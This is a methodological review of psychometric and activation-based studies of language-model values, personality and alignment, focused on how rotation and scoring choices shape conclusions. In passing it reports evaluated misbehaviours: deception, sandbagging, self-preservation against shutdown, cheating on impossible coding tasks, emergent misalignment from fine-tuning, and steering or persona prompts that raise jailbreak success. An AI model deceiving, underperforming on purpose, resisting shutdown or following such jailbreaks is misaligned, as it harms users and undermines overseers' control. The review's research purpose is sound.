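The CFI figures are not comparable. CFI measures fit against a baseline that depends only on the data. The published figures imply baseline RMSEAs of roughly .21, .15 and .13, so the three tests can't have used equivalent data. Ye and colleagues tested their own system on half of the measurements and Schwartz's on all of them. Their system's higher CFI may partly reflect stronger correlations among the measurements it was tested on.

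The test was also poorly suited to Schwartz's theory. An embedding model assigned each new value to the Schwartz value closest in meaning. Neighbouring values in Schwartz's circle overlap by design, so a standard confirmatory model, which ties each item to one factor, should fit badly even if the circle is right.

Ye and colleagues fit a circular model to their five factors and concluded that the factors form a circle. But five factors have only ten correlations, and the general form of the model has ten free parameters: four angles, five communalities and one number for how fast correlations fall with distance. With as many parameters as correlations, the fit cannot test whether the factors form a circle.

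Predicting safety is a more useful test of these sets of values. A linear classifier used the value scores to predict which of two models was safer on a benchmark. It was right 87 ± 9% of the time with the five factors, 81 ± 15% with Schwartz's four values and 74 ± 16% with his ten. The ranges overlap, and the paper lists safety scores for only 17 models, so the ten-value classifier may have done worst because it had the most weights to estimate.

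Because the classifier is linear and uses all the scores, this result can support the five-dimensional space but not the five named axes. The published weights are similar in size, from .74 to .89 in absolute value, and are negative for risk-taking and self-competence. Rotating the axes so that one points along this weighted combination would give that factor a weight of 1.79 and the other four a weight of zero, without changing any prediction. The finding that self-competence undermines safety would then become a finding about a single "safety" factor.

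The choice of axes did matter in another test. Ye and colleagues trained a model towards a target score on each value, with a penalty equal to the sum of the absolute differences from those targets, which changes under rotation. Training with the new system gave slightly better harmlessness than training with Schwartz's ten values (−1.26 against −1.40) and almost the same helpfulness (2.16 against 2.13). But the two value systems span different spaces, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the choice of axes. To support the named axes, the team would also have had to train with rotated versions of their own five scores.

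### ValueLex

Biedma and colleagues made an earlier attempt to derive a value system from language models in 2024, called ValueLex, and arrived at three dimensions: competence, character and integrity. According to Ye and colleagues, Biedma's team directly asked models to list the words that best represented their values, varied sampling settings such as temperature to get different answers, and treated two values as related if they often appeared in the same list.

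How often values appear in the same list is weak evidence of how they correlate. Someone who has written "honesty" may leave out "truthfulness" because it adds little, so closely related values may rarely appear together. Ye and colleagues found that the ValueLex correlations generally contradicted Schwartz's circle, and that ValueLex's word list had no close match for achievement, self-direction or hedonism.

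Their use of the human circle as a standard is awkward, though. If language models need a value system of their own, a departure from it might be a discovery rather than an error. Rotation also can't resolve the difference between three dimensions and five, because the two systems started from different measurements.

### The circle inside the network

Other researchers look for the circle in a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes as it processes text. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) collected answers to real user questions and sorted them by whether they expressed a given value. The difference between the two groups' average activations gives a direction for that value. The team computed an "intrinsic" direction from answers given without a value prompt and a "prompted" direction from answers given under a system prompt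 that assigned the value, then extracted what the two had in common.

In a PCA of the ten common directions in Qwen2.5-7B, the first two components explained 72.5% of the variance. Ten unrelated directions of equal length would give only 22%, because centring leaves nine dimensions and two components cover two of them. The directions therefore have a strong low-dimensional structure, but it need not be Schwartz's circle.

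To compare the two, Han and colleagues used Procrustes rotation with rescaling. An R² of 1 would be a perfect match.

| Model | Four higher-order values | Random directions | Ten values | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | .71 | .56 | .29 | .23 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | .60 | .53 | .24 | .24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .64 | .53 | .25 | .25 |

The study describes the match for the four higher-order values as strong, but random directions do nearly as well. Four points in a plane have only eight coordinates, and shifting, rotating and rescaling the points can adjust four of them. For the ten values, only the larger Qwen model clearly beats random directions. All three models beat a baseline with shuffled value labels (about .17), but this shows little because random directions beat it too. Because the comparison allows rotation, even a perfect match would not identify the axes.

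### Knowing values and holding them

A model could have such a circle because it has values of its own, or because it has learned how people use value words. People who write about ambition often mention status too, and a model has to learn this to predict text well, regardless of what it would choose itself.

The way Han and colleagues found their directions doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because an answer that expresses security as a value also contains words about security. Some of the neurons that contribute to the common direction for tradition respond to religion and ritual in ordinary web pages written by other people. But the directions also affect the model's answers. When the team added the intrinsic directions to the model's activations, its scores for the corresponding values rose by an average of 1.9 points on an English questionnaire with a six-point scale,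 and the prompted directions raised them by 2.4. The model evidently uses these directions when it expresses values, but it could express a value without holding it.

The prompted directions differed from the intrinsic ones in similar ways across all ten values, so they also contain something that isn't specific to any one value. Adding the average difference to Llama 3.1 8B, together with system prompts that encouraged compliance, raised the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark from 13% to about 96%. Part of what looks like a value under a value prompt may therefore be a readiness to follow instructions, which is another reason for caution about the 20 value prompts behind the five-factor system.

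The best evidence for the knowledge explanation comes from base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to answer as an assistant. Abootorabi and colleagues extracted directions for 20 values by several methods and checked whether values close together on the circle had similar directions. With the best method, the correlation was .51 in the base version of Qwen3.5-9B and .33 after instruction tuning. With the simplest method, which subtracts average activations, it fell from .46 to .24. The circle is clearer in the base model, which has learned to imitate many authors and has no obvious values of its own. The drop is not conclusive evidence, however, because instruction tuning may also have made the directions harder to extract.

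Even the correlation of .51 means the circle accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in similarity. The published p-value, below 10⁻¹³, was calculated as if the 190 pairs of values were independent, although they come from only 20 directions. Many of the texts also expressed several values, which could make neighbouring directions similar. When Abootorabi and colleagues repeated the analysis with texts that mostly had one value label, the correlations fell but remained significant.

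Directions can control behaviour without forming a circle. Methods that optimise a direction for its effect on the model's answers steered the target value about as well as the other methods, but their directions showed no significant circle. Their effects on other values were also less predictable. Steering with directions that followed the circle tended to raise neighbouring values and lower opposite ones, as the theory predicts. This predictability is useful to a developer whether the circle represents the model's values or its knowledge of human ones.

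The distinction also matters for trained evaluators. *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a score of .75 for how well a trained verifier reproduced the order of Schwartz's values, regardless of the starting point on the circle. Scoring only the order suits the theory well, but this score left out power and security, whose measurements were unstable. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026) argues that researchers should establish whether a model can recognise a value in ordinary language before asking whether the model endorses it.

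### Do models have stable priorities?

Ranking tasks test endorsement more directly, because a model can't agree with everything. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) asked 35 people and 12 models to order 140 moral statements by priority. They factor-analysed the people instead of the statements, so each factor was a shared viewpoint. After varimax rotation, the three factors were empathic protection, civic decency, and liberty and accountability.

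The comparison with the models allowed for rotation, so the choice of varimax did not affect it. The best match was .37, for GPT-5.1. Unrelated loadings for 140 items and three equally strong factors would reach about .12 after such a rotation, so the resemblance is weak. The human factors also describe differences between people, while each model's factors describe differences between ten runs of that model. Three of the models gave rankings that were too uniform, in at least one setting, to yield three dimensions to compare.

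Average rankings avoid this problem, but they did not closely resemble the human viewpoints either. The median correlation between a model's average ranking and the human viewpoint most similar to it was .14, and the highest was .33.

Sensitivity to wording casts more doubt on the idea of stable values. When Zheng and colleagues paraphrased the instructions, GPT-5.1's average ranking over three runs correlated only .10 with its original average at temperature 0 and .30 at temperature 0.7. Individual runs with the same wording correlated about .47 with each other, so the three-run averages should have correlated about .7 if wording had no effect. GPT-5.1 may have no stable order of priorities over these statements, or sorting 140 of them at once may be a poor way to measure it.

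### Who decides what an item measures?

The largest of these studies used Schwartz's ten values as its dimensions instead of looking for dimensions in the models' answers. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, to 106 models in 625 contexts. They had labelled each question in advance as counting for, counting against or irrelevant to each of the ten values. Any respondent would therefore receive ten scores, even one who answered at random. The study can describe how models score on Schwartz's values, but it can't show that the models' own values are structured the way his theory proposes.

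Zhang and colleagues conclude that models have a narrow core of values outside the usual human range. The core looks narrow partly because they compare repeated answers from one model with answers from many different people. One of their five human types scores low on all ten values, which seems to reflect how people use rating scales more than what they prioritize.

Labels assigned in advance can be badly wrong. In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked people how similar texts were to their own thoughts and compared the ratings with the same people's scores on a Schwartz values questionnaire. In samples from two existing datasets, the ratings correlated with scores on the labeled value for only 5% and 10% of the texts. For their own benchmark, the team assigned a text to a value only if the absolute correlation between ratings and scores was at least .3 across about 46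 people.

This is a better rule, but it lets in many errors. With 520 texts and ten values there are 5,200 correlations, and about 220 of them would pass by chance if none were real, compared with the 549 in the benchmark. The rule also assumes that a text that indicates benevolence in people indicates it in language models.

The results depend heavily on such choices. On Value Portrait, 44 models tended to favour benevolence, security and self-direction and to give achievement a low priority. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, stimulation ranked first for 9 of the 12 models listed as closed-source, achievement often ranked in the top three, and security never did.

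## Is alignment a single factor?

Researchers who study traits and values in language models usually expect several dimensions, but some who study alignment (how reliably a model acts as people intend) report only one. In their data, models that stay honest under pressure also tend to protect privacy, resist manipulation and refuse harmful requests. Psychologists have argued over a similar claim since Spearman proposed that one general factor, g, underlies all mental abilities.

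### The dispute over g

Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one subject or test tended to do well in the others. In the 1930s Thurstone's rotation to simple structure made the general factor, g, disappear by spreading it over several abilities, such as verbal comprehension, skill with numbers and spatial thinking. But when he later let these abilities correlate, the correlations were positive, and factoring them brought back a general factor at a higher level.

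Godfrey Thomson, a British educational psychologist, accepted the positive correlations but denied that they needed a common cause. According to *A Gaggle of g's*, Thomson began in 1916 with dice experiments in which overlapping group factors produced the pattern that Spearman had attributed to g. In the mature version of the theory, the mind contains a large number N of small independent "bonds", and each test draws on a random sample of them. If test i uses a share pᵢ of the bonds and test j a share pⱼ, they have about Npᵢpⱼ bonds in common, so their correlation is

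Npᵢpⱼ / √(Npᵢ × Npⱼ) = √pᵢ × √pⱼ

A single factor with loadings √pᵢ and √pⱼ would give the same correlation, √(pᵢpⱼ). If every test uses half the bonds, all the correlations are .5, even though no bond enters every test. Cosma Shalizi points out in his notes on *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* that the model produces the same patterns of correlations as factor models, so we can't use correlations to choose between them.

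In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould accused believers in g of reification, the mistake of treating a product of calculation as a thing in the head. His main argument was that Thurstone had made g disappear by rotating the axes, which should not be possible if g were real. The psychologist John Carroll, who had reanalysed more than 400 datasets and placed g above eight broad abilities, replied in 1995 that Gould had misunderstood the nature and purpose of factor analysis. Carroll had the better argument about rotation, because no change of axes removes the positive correlations among test scores. Gould's warning against reification still holds, because Thomson had shown that those correlations need not come from one cause.

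### Why positive correlations always give a general component

A first principal component with all-positive weights is weak evidence of anything, because all-positive correlations guarantee one. The first component is the set of weights w, with squares summing to one, that maximises

Σᵢⱼ wᵢwⱼrᵢⱼ

Suppose every correlation rᵢⱼ is positive but some weights are positive and others negative. Flipping the negative weights to positive, without changing their size, makes every negative term in the sum Σᵢⱼ rᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ positive. This increases the sum, so weights with mixed signs can't be optimal. A weight can't be zero either, because at the optimum each wᵢ is proportional to Σⱼ rᵢⱼwⱼ, which is positive.

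The average correlation r̄ also sets a minimum size for the component. Giving all p items equal weight captures a share of the variance equal to

(1 + (p − 1)r̄) / p

and the first component, being the best choice of weights, must capture at least as much.

The apparent size of the general factor also depends on which of several equally well-fitting solutions the analyst reports. For example, two honesty items and two safety items might have correlations of .64 within each pair and .32 between pairs. All four solutions below reproduce these correlations exactly.

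| Solution | Loadings of an honesty item | Loadings of a safety item | Variance credited to a general factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| General axis and a contrast | .69, .40 | .69, −.40 | 48% |
| Varimax | .77, .21 | .21, .77 | None |
| Two factors that correlate .50 | .80, 0 | 0, .80 | None |
| Bifactor (general, honesty, safety) | .57, .57, 0 | .57, 0, .57 | 32% |

A hierarchical solution explains the correlation between the two factors by a general factor above them, on which each loads .71. Multiplying each item's loading on its own factor by that factor's loading on the general factor (.80 × .71 = .57) gives the item's general loading in the bifactor solution. In that solution, every item loads directly on the general factor and on one group factor, and all the factors are uncorrelated. Carroll's g is a general factor of this kind. A PCA would instead give a first component with 57% of the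 variance. All of these figures are correct, so people who disagree about whether the general factor is "large" may be disagreeing about which figure to quote.

### Thirty-seven behaviours in 24 models

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models from nine developers on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours. Many scenarios apply pressure over several turns. In one, a user asks for help polishing a loss-making business plan. When the model objects, the user replies that a co-founder agreed with the numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the responses from 1 to 5.

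In a PCA of the models' average scores, the first component explained 60.2% of the variance and the second 7.8%. The correlations between behaviours averaged .54, and 95.3% of them were positive. Petrova and Burden compare the first component to g. They suggest that future tests could measure a few behaviours as proxies for the rest, and that training on one behaviour might improve others.

The paper describes the factor structure as robust because several indicators agree, including a Cronbach's alpha of .978. But these indicators largely restate the average correlation between behaviours. With 37 behaviours and an average correlation of .54, the first component must explain at least 55% of the variance, and alpha must be .978. The high average correlation is the actual finding, and it is striking. Parallel analysis kept only one component, but it tends to miss later components when the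 first is this large, because they have little variance left with which to exceed the corresponding components from random data.

Self-preservation is the only behaviour with a negative loading (−.11). Petrova and Burden give a 5 to a model that supports keeping its own kill switch, so the negative loading means that models with higher general scores did slightly worse on this behaviour. They interpret it the other way, as evidence that better-aligned models show less self-preservation. With only 24 models, the 95% interval runs from about −.49 to .30, so the safest reading is that willingness to accept shutdown is unrelated to the other behaviours.

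Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests), evaluation awareness and corrigibility also load weakly on the general factor, at .23, .37 and .47 respectively. Nearly all the models scored close to the maximum on these three, so there is little variation to correlate with anything. Still, the general score is least informative about some of the behaviours that matter most for human control.

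Capability is a rival explanation for the general component. For 19 of the models, scores on the component correlate .72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a summary of capability benchmarks. Petrova and Burden conclude that capability explains about 52% of the variance in these scores. The interval around .72 is wide (roughly .40 to .89), so the true share could be between a sixth and more than three quarters. If capability affects the behaviours only through the general component, controlling for capability would lower the average correlation between behaviours from .54 to about .36, and the first component would still explain at least 37% of the variance. A general component would therefore probably remain, but only a PCA of scores adjusted for capability could confirm this.

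### Why does OpenAI's analysis look so different?

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) asked the same question of 13 of the company's models, using 33 alignment evaluations. The average rank correlation between evaluations was only .107. The first component explained 28.2% of the variance, compared with 15.3–20.8% when the team shuffled each evaluation's scores across models. After the team removed the part of each score that three capability benchmarks could predict, the average correlation fell to .063, but the first component's share was almost unchanged at 28.8%.

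Both teams report shared structure, but of different kinds. If rank correlations are a fair guide, an equally weighted sum of OpenAI's 33 evaluations captures only about 13% of the variance, less than half of what the first component captures. That component must then lie at least 46° from the equally weighted sum. In Petrova and Burden's data, the angle is about 17°. Their component is therefore close to an overall alignment score, while OpenAI's gives more weight to particular evaluations, including ones for deception, factuality and harmful sycophancy. OpenAI's component generalises modestly to evaluations left out of the PCA, with an average correlation of .288, or .165 after adjusting for capability.

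The choice of models could explain much of the gap. In Petrova and Burden's results, Anthropic's three models are among the top four and Mistral's three are the bottom three. About 85% of the variance in overall scores lies between developers, compared with about 35% for random groups of the same sizes. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested one developer's models, so their data contain no variation between developers. If each behaviour reflects a general factor plus an unrelated remainder, cutting the models' spread on the general factor to a third while the remainders stay the same lowers the average correlation from .54 to about .11. GPT-5 Mini and a version of GPT-5.2 appear in both studies, and they differ by only 0.25 points, while all 24 models span 1.74 points.

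Using Claude as the judge for all 37 scores may also have inflated the correlations. If its grades partly reflect a model's general manner, such as a careful tone, that manner will raise all the scores together. Petrova and Burden ruled out the possibility that Claude favours its own models, since judges from OpenAI and Google also rated Claude models higher, by about the same margin. The three judges could still share a bias. Human raters largely agreed with Claude's scores (r = .84 on 50 scenarios) but hardly at all on which specific failures had occurred (F1 = .11, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the scores may depend more on overall impressions than on the behaviour in question. A shared bias is less likely to affect all of OpenAI's evaluations, because they came from many groups and used different graders.

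The third difference is what the evaluations reward. Petrova and Burden's list contains closely related entries, such as "deception" and "strategic deception", which correlate .93. The battery in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) includes an over-refusal benchmark, which rewards answering harmless requests that merely look harmful. Across 134 models, scores on it correlate between −.67 and −.77 with two benchmarks that reward refusing harmful requests. A single factor explains 47% of the variance in the eight benchmarks and fits very badly (RMSEA = .32). An analyst could make most of the correlations positive by reversing the over-refusal scores, but the general factor would then measure strictness, and a higher score would no longer be better.

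Fonseca Rivera and colleagues prefer three correlated factors (refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm), which explain 77% of the variance. The scoring methods may partly account for these factors too. Language-model judges scored all four benchmarks on the refusal strictness factor. Simple text matching scored both benchmarks on the contextual harm factor, although one of them consists of plainly harmful requests with little context. The truthfulness factor combines a truthfulness test with a test of refusing harmful requests, and neither used a general-purpose judge or text matching. The three factors therefore coincide with three ways of scoring. The negative correlations are harder to explain this way, because the over-refusal benchmark and the benchmarks it correlates negatively with all used language-model judges.

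A narrow enough test battery will usually look one-dimensional. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), the first eigenvalue for a single jailbreak benchmark is 7.37 times the second, about the same ratio as in Petrova and Burden's data. The researchers infer that models refuse different kinds of harmful requests through a shared mechanism. They also cite evidence from inside the networks, because the eigenvalues alone can't establish a shared mechanism. Thomson's bonds could produce the same eigenvalues without one.

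### What changes when training rewards good behaviour?

A correlation between honesty and safety across models could arise because one tendency underlies both, or because developers who work hard on honesty also work hard on safety. An experiment can distinguish these explanations by changing how one model is trained and measuring behaviours that the change did not target.

Jagadeesh and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for responses that a grader scores highly. They wrote synthetic conversations that test 15 traits, including truthfulness, corrigibility and fairness, in 12 domains. These conversations made up 5% of one model's training data, while a comparison model trained only on standard data, with the same amount of computation. The first model did better on 44 of 53 independently built evaluations, and its average across all 53 was 9.1 percentage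 points higher. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines.

A stricter version used only health conversations for the 5%. The resulting model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, by 11.3 points on average. On impossible coding tasks, which tempt a model to cheat, its score for not cheating rose from .136 to .400. Developers' habits can't explain this result, because the training added no examples about honest coding. The reward also seems to have mattered, since none of ten representative evaluations improved significantly when the team kept the multi-domain conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead.

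This is much better evidence of a link inside the model than any correlation between models, but it does not identify the link. The link may be refusal, which rose from 13.2% to 23.9% of responses on the alignment evaluations. The team therefore compared only cases in which neither model refused, and found gains on 19 of 20 evaluations, averaging .110. The average gain was .199 on the seven evaluations that measure traits from the training itself and .061 on the other 13. Almost no advantage remained on anti-scheming (+.002) or deception in written reasoning (−.003), but the gain on the coding tasks was still large (+.218). More refusal may explain much of the improvement on some evaluations but not on others.

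A general factor could also reflect capability. The multi-domain model also improved by 4.7 points on graduate-level science questions and by 7.1 points on software engineering tasks. Jagadeesh and colleagues present this as good news because alignment training did not reduce the model's abilities. But it makes a general alignment factor harder to establish, because the training changed capability as well as alignment.

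Even a perfectly controlled experiment of this kind could not show that alignment is a single factor, because one change in training produces one list of score changes, and one list always lies along one direction. To count dimensions, researchers need to try many different interventions and check whether the resulting lists are proportional to each other. If health training and legal training raised the same evaluations in the same ratios, that would support a single factor, but improvements on different evaluations would not.

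### How many dimensions does misalignment have?

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes it misbehave on unrelated prompts. Most studies measure the effect by one overall rate. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) instead fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 harmful datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy, discrimination and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They left out test items from the same subject area as the training data. They scored each shift as a fraction of how much worse the behaviour could have become.

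They then calculated an effective number of dimensions. If sₖ is the share of variance that component k explains, this number is

1 / Σₖ sₖ²

The participation ratio is 1 if one component explains all the variance and 8 if eight components explain equal shares. It was 1.63, compared with 7.38 for shuffled data. The first component explained 77.5% of the variance, with positive loadings for all eight behaviours. The second (9.8%) was mostly deception, and the third (4.1%) was mostly CBRN risk.

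This is weaker support for a single factor of misalignment than it first appears, because Domingues and colleagues subtracted each dataset's average profile before the calculation. The 1.63 therefore describes how the eight models differ in their responses to the same dataset, and they differ mainly in how much they respond. Ministral-3-14B shifted by .565 on average and Qwen3.8-27B by .001, possibly because the fine-tuning method reached less of Qwen's unusual architecture. A model that barely changes overall will barely change on any behaviour, so these differences in size can produce a large first component by themselves. The subtraction also removed most of the evidence on whether different kinds of bad training push models in different directions.

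Other results from the same experiment suggest that they do. On the eight questions that most earlier studies used, insecure code and incorrect mathematics both gave a misalignment rate of zero, averaged over the models. Yet the insecure code raised discrimination by .18, while the mathematics raised deception by .31. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than .20 on at least one behaviour. The overall rate correlates strongly with the size of the average shift (ρ = .84), but it leaves 40.5% of the variation in the profiles unexplained.

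Deception departs most from the common pattern. In Gemma-4-31B it rose by .425, while none of the other seven behaviours rose by more than .066. The scoring exaggerates this contrast because the model already failed 70% of the deception items before fine-tuning, and its failure rate rose by only about 12 percentage points. Training on good answers to mostly the same prompts also had uneven effects. It reduced deception by .114 but left sycophancy unchanged and made hallucination slightly worse, so improvement does not always spread as widely as it did in OpenAI's experiment. However, the methods differ, since these models only imitated correct answers and were not rewarded for honesty or fairness.

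Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, also found that truthfulness can change separately from other kinds of good behaviour. They fine-tuned 12 open models and GPT-4o on insecure code, using two random seeds for each open model. Of roughly 25 runs, seven made the model significantly more misaligned and 13 made it significantly less truthful. Only five runs did both, and chance alone would produce an overlap of three or four. Yet in Petrova and Burden's data, deception has one of the highest loadings on the general component, at .955. Part of the conflict may come from different definitions of deception. Domingues and colleagues count a response as deceptive when it contradicts facts that the model knows or that the prompt supplies, whereas Petrova and Burden measure whether a model refuses to engage in deceptive practices, which is closer to refusing a harmful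 request.

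## Do activation directions settle which traits are real?

Questionnaires and behaviour scores can't determine which axes are the real traits, because they contain only correlations between outputs. With language models, researchers can also read and change every number the network computes. If a network had a direction for caution in its activations but none for reserve, that would be a good reason to call caution the trait. Several teams have found directions for traits, and adding these to the activations changes what the models write. But which axis a direction represents depends largely on how the researcher constructs it.

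### Contrasts and components

One method starts from a contrast, as the studies of value directions did. The researcher subtracts the average activations h at one layer under prompts for two opposite behaviours:

d = (average h when the model acts cautiously) − (average h when it acts boldly)

The same prompts always give the same direction d, so the calculation leaves no choice of rotation. But the researcher chooses the axis by choosing which prompts to contrast. In the four-item example, prompts for cautious and bold answers would give a caution direction, and prompts for elaborate and terse answers would give an elaboration direction. The calculation can't show that a trait does not exist, because the average activations for two sets of prompts almost always differ.

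The other method averages the activations for each of many personas, subtracts the overall average and runs a PCA on the results. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) builds both kinds of direction from the same personas. Its contrast direction for deception is the average activation of the deceptive personas minus that of the honest ones, while its first principal component is the direction of greatest variance, computed without these labels.

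These components depend on which personas the researcher includes. In *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026), the first component runs from refusal to frustration, the second separates Chinese from Indian culture, and the third separates a style with emoji from one with capital letters. A list without personas for culture or typography probably would not have produced the last two.

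### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used a much broader list of 275 roles, from consultant and reviewer to ghost and leviathan. They prompted Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play each role in 1,200 answers. For each role, they averaged the activations separately for answers that played it fully and answers in which the model still identified itself as an AI, which gave 377 to 463 vectors per model. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), a philosophical paper on which parts of a language model might count as a mind, reports that 4 components explain 70% of the variance in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama.

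The first component is much the same in all three models, and the roles' positions on it correlate above .92 for every pair of models. Characters such as bards and ghosts are at one end, and evaluators and consultants are at the other. The models' default assistant character, which was not one of the roles, lies almost at the consultants' end of this component but well inside the range on the next nine. When Lu and colleagues replaced the roles with 240 traits, the first component similarly separated assistant-like traits (conscientious, calm) from traits that developers discourage (flippant, bitter).

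This is unusually good evidence for a direction that several models share, although the design may have exaggerated that direction's importance. At least 100 roles contributed two vectors to each PCA, one for when the model still called itself an AI and one for when it did not. The two vectors differ mainly in how far the model has left its assistant character, which adds variance along something like the first component. A PCA of only the fully played roles would show how large this effect is.

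### Do the later components differ between models?

The later components match less well. Qwen's and Llama's second components correlate .89 with each other but less than .61 with Gemma's. Their third components correlate .56, and both are nearly orthogonal to Gemma's. Lu and colleagues interpret the second component as running from collective to individual characters in Qwen and Llama, but from informal to systematic ones in Gemma.

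It would be easy to conclude that Gemma organises characters differently. But correlations between single components do not distinguish a different space from the same space with turned axes. When two components explain similar amounts of variance, a small difference between models can turn them a long way. Suppose the components explain shares λ₂ and λ₃ of the variance in one model, and that the same two directions have a covariance of e in another. If nothing else changes, the second model's components are turned by an angle θ, where

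tan 2θ = 2e / (λ₂ − λ₃)

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports a PCA of directions for 171 emotions in which the first three components explain about 27%, 13.4% and 11.6% of the variance. Because the second and third components have similar variances, a covariance between them equal to 0.9% of the total variance would rotate them by 22.5°. The same covariance between the first and second would rotate them by less than 4°. This may be why an earlier study found that arousal was spread over the second and third components in proportions that varied by layer.

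For the roles, however, a rotation within the first three components can't be the whole explanation. Rotating two axes by an angle θ within their plane gives each a similarity of cos θ with its old position. So if Gemma's second component correlates about .6 with another model's, the two models' third components should also correlate about .6, or at least .4 after allowing for the imperfect match between their first components. The reported correlation is close to zero. Either the models' spaces differ, or Gemma's third component corresponds to a mixture that includes the other models' fourth, fifth and later components.

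A regression could test whether Qwen has the same dimension as Gemma's third component, but at a different angle. It would predict 275 roles' positions on Gemma's component from their positions on Qwen's first ten. An R² near 1 would mean that Qwen has the dimension, whereas ten unrelated predictors would explain only about 4% of the variance. Rotating Qwen's ten components among themselves would not change the R².

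### Why Lu and colleagues use a contrast

Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average of all fully played roles. They recommend this contrast over the first component because the first component is not guaranteed to be an assistant axis in every model.

The two definitions give similar but not identical directions. At the middle layer their cosine is above .71 in each model, so they are less than 45° apart. This is a large overlap in a space with thousands of dimensions, where unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular. But 45° is also the angle between helpfulness and elaboration in the four-item example. The team nevertheless found that both directions worked equally well for changing the models' behaviour.

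Prompts that tell a model to play a harmful character succeeded 65% to 89% of the time. Preventing activations from falling too far towards the non-assistant end of the axis cut harmful responses by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without reducing their scores on four capability tests. However, a single axis does not capture everything that matters for safety. "Angel" and "demon" lie about equally far from the assistant, but a model that has just played a demon gives more harmful answers.

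Beckmann and Butlin distinguish three hypotheses about such results. The first is that single directions control behaviour across most contexts. The second is that these directions form a space with few dimensions, and the third is that this space contains stable regions corresponding to coherent characters. Only the first depends on the choice of axes, because a cluster of points remains a cluster whichever axes one chooses. They consider the first well supported, but note that evidence for the second comes from a single study by Lu and colleagues.

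### Two axes of personality impressions

Researchers can also apply PCA to directions for traits. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, asked whether Qwen2.5-7B relates traits to one another as people do. Their human data were ratings of 2,000 fictional characters on scales such as warm–cold. They prompted the model to act out both ends of each scale and subtracted the average activations for one end from those for the other, which gave 385 directions.

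The first component explained 37% of the variance and separated knowledgeable and precise characters from ignorant and vague ones. The second explained 22% and separated warm and kind characters from cold and cruel ones. No other component reached 10%. These two axes resemble the intellectual and social dimensions that Seymour Rosenberg and his colleagues reported in 1968 from people's judgements of which traits go together.

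The evidence for this plane is better than the evidence for its axes. Rosenberg's team used multidimensional scaling, which places similar traits close together on a map, and rotating the map does not change the distances between traits. If it were rotated by 45°, one axis would run from bad to good impressions, and the other from clever but cold people to warm but foolish ones. In the PCA, the unequal variances determine the axes, but those variances depend partly on how many intellectual and social scales the inventory contains.

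Geng and colleagues' main result does not depend on a choice of axes. For each of the 73,920 pairs of scales, they compared the correlation in the human ratings with the similarity between the model's directions for the two scales. Across pairs, the two measures correlated at .77, or .71 after they removed near-synonyms.

Part of this agreement probably comes from the prompts, which named the characters people had rated highest or lowest on each scale. When people rate characters similarly on two scales, the prompts for those scales tend to name the same characters, which alone would make the model's directions similar. When the prompts left out the names, the correlation on a matched set of 220 scales fell from .775 to .635, which is still strong and is the better estimate of what the model itself contributes. As with the circle of values, the model may simply have learned how people think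 traits go together. The authors also caution that they did not test whether the model uses this structure.

### Are the Big Five directions orthogonal?

Studies of the Big Five disagree about whether the traits have independent directions. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (Frising and Balcells, 2025) found five nearly orthogonal directions in Llama 3.3 70B. *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, 2026) found considerable overlap between the directions in two smaller models, Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B.

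The studies used different methods as well as different models, and the difference in methods alone could produce the disagreement. Frising and Balcells had the model answer a Big Five questionnaire as 406 fictional characters, then used regression to find the direction that best predicted each trait score. Bhandari and colleagues took the difference between the average activations for texts labelled high on a trait and those for texts labelled low.

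Suppose a layer encodes two traits along perpendicular directions a₁ and a₂ of equal length, and that the traits correlate r across characters. Characters who are high on one trait then tend to be high on the other, so the differences between averages point along

d₁ = a₁ + r a₂ and d₂ = r a₁ + a₂

The cosine between these two directions is 2r/(1 + r²), which is .80 when r = .5. A regression without noise would instead correct for the other trait and return a₁ and a₂, whose cosine is zero. Both results describe the same network correctly, because the first shows how activations differ between high and low scorers, while the second shows which direction best predicts each score.

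This may not fully explain the result of Frising and Balcells, because they averaged the activations of all characters with the same score before running the regression. Averaging makes it harder to correct for a correlated trait. It also leaves at most 41 points per trait, one for each possible total from 10 to 50, in a space with thousands of dimensions. Noise in so few points would also make the directions look nearly perpendicular. The directions are not just noise, however, since they separated adjectives associated with high and low levels of each trait.

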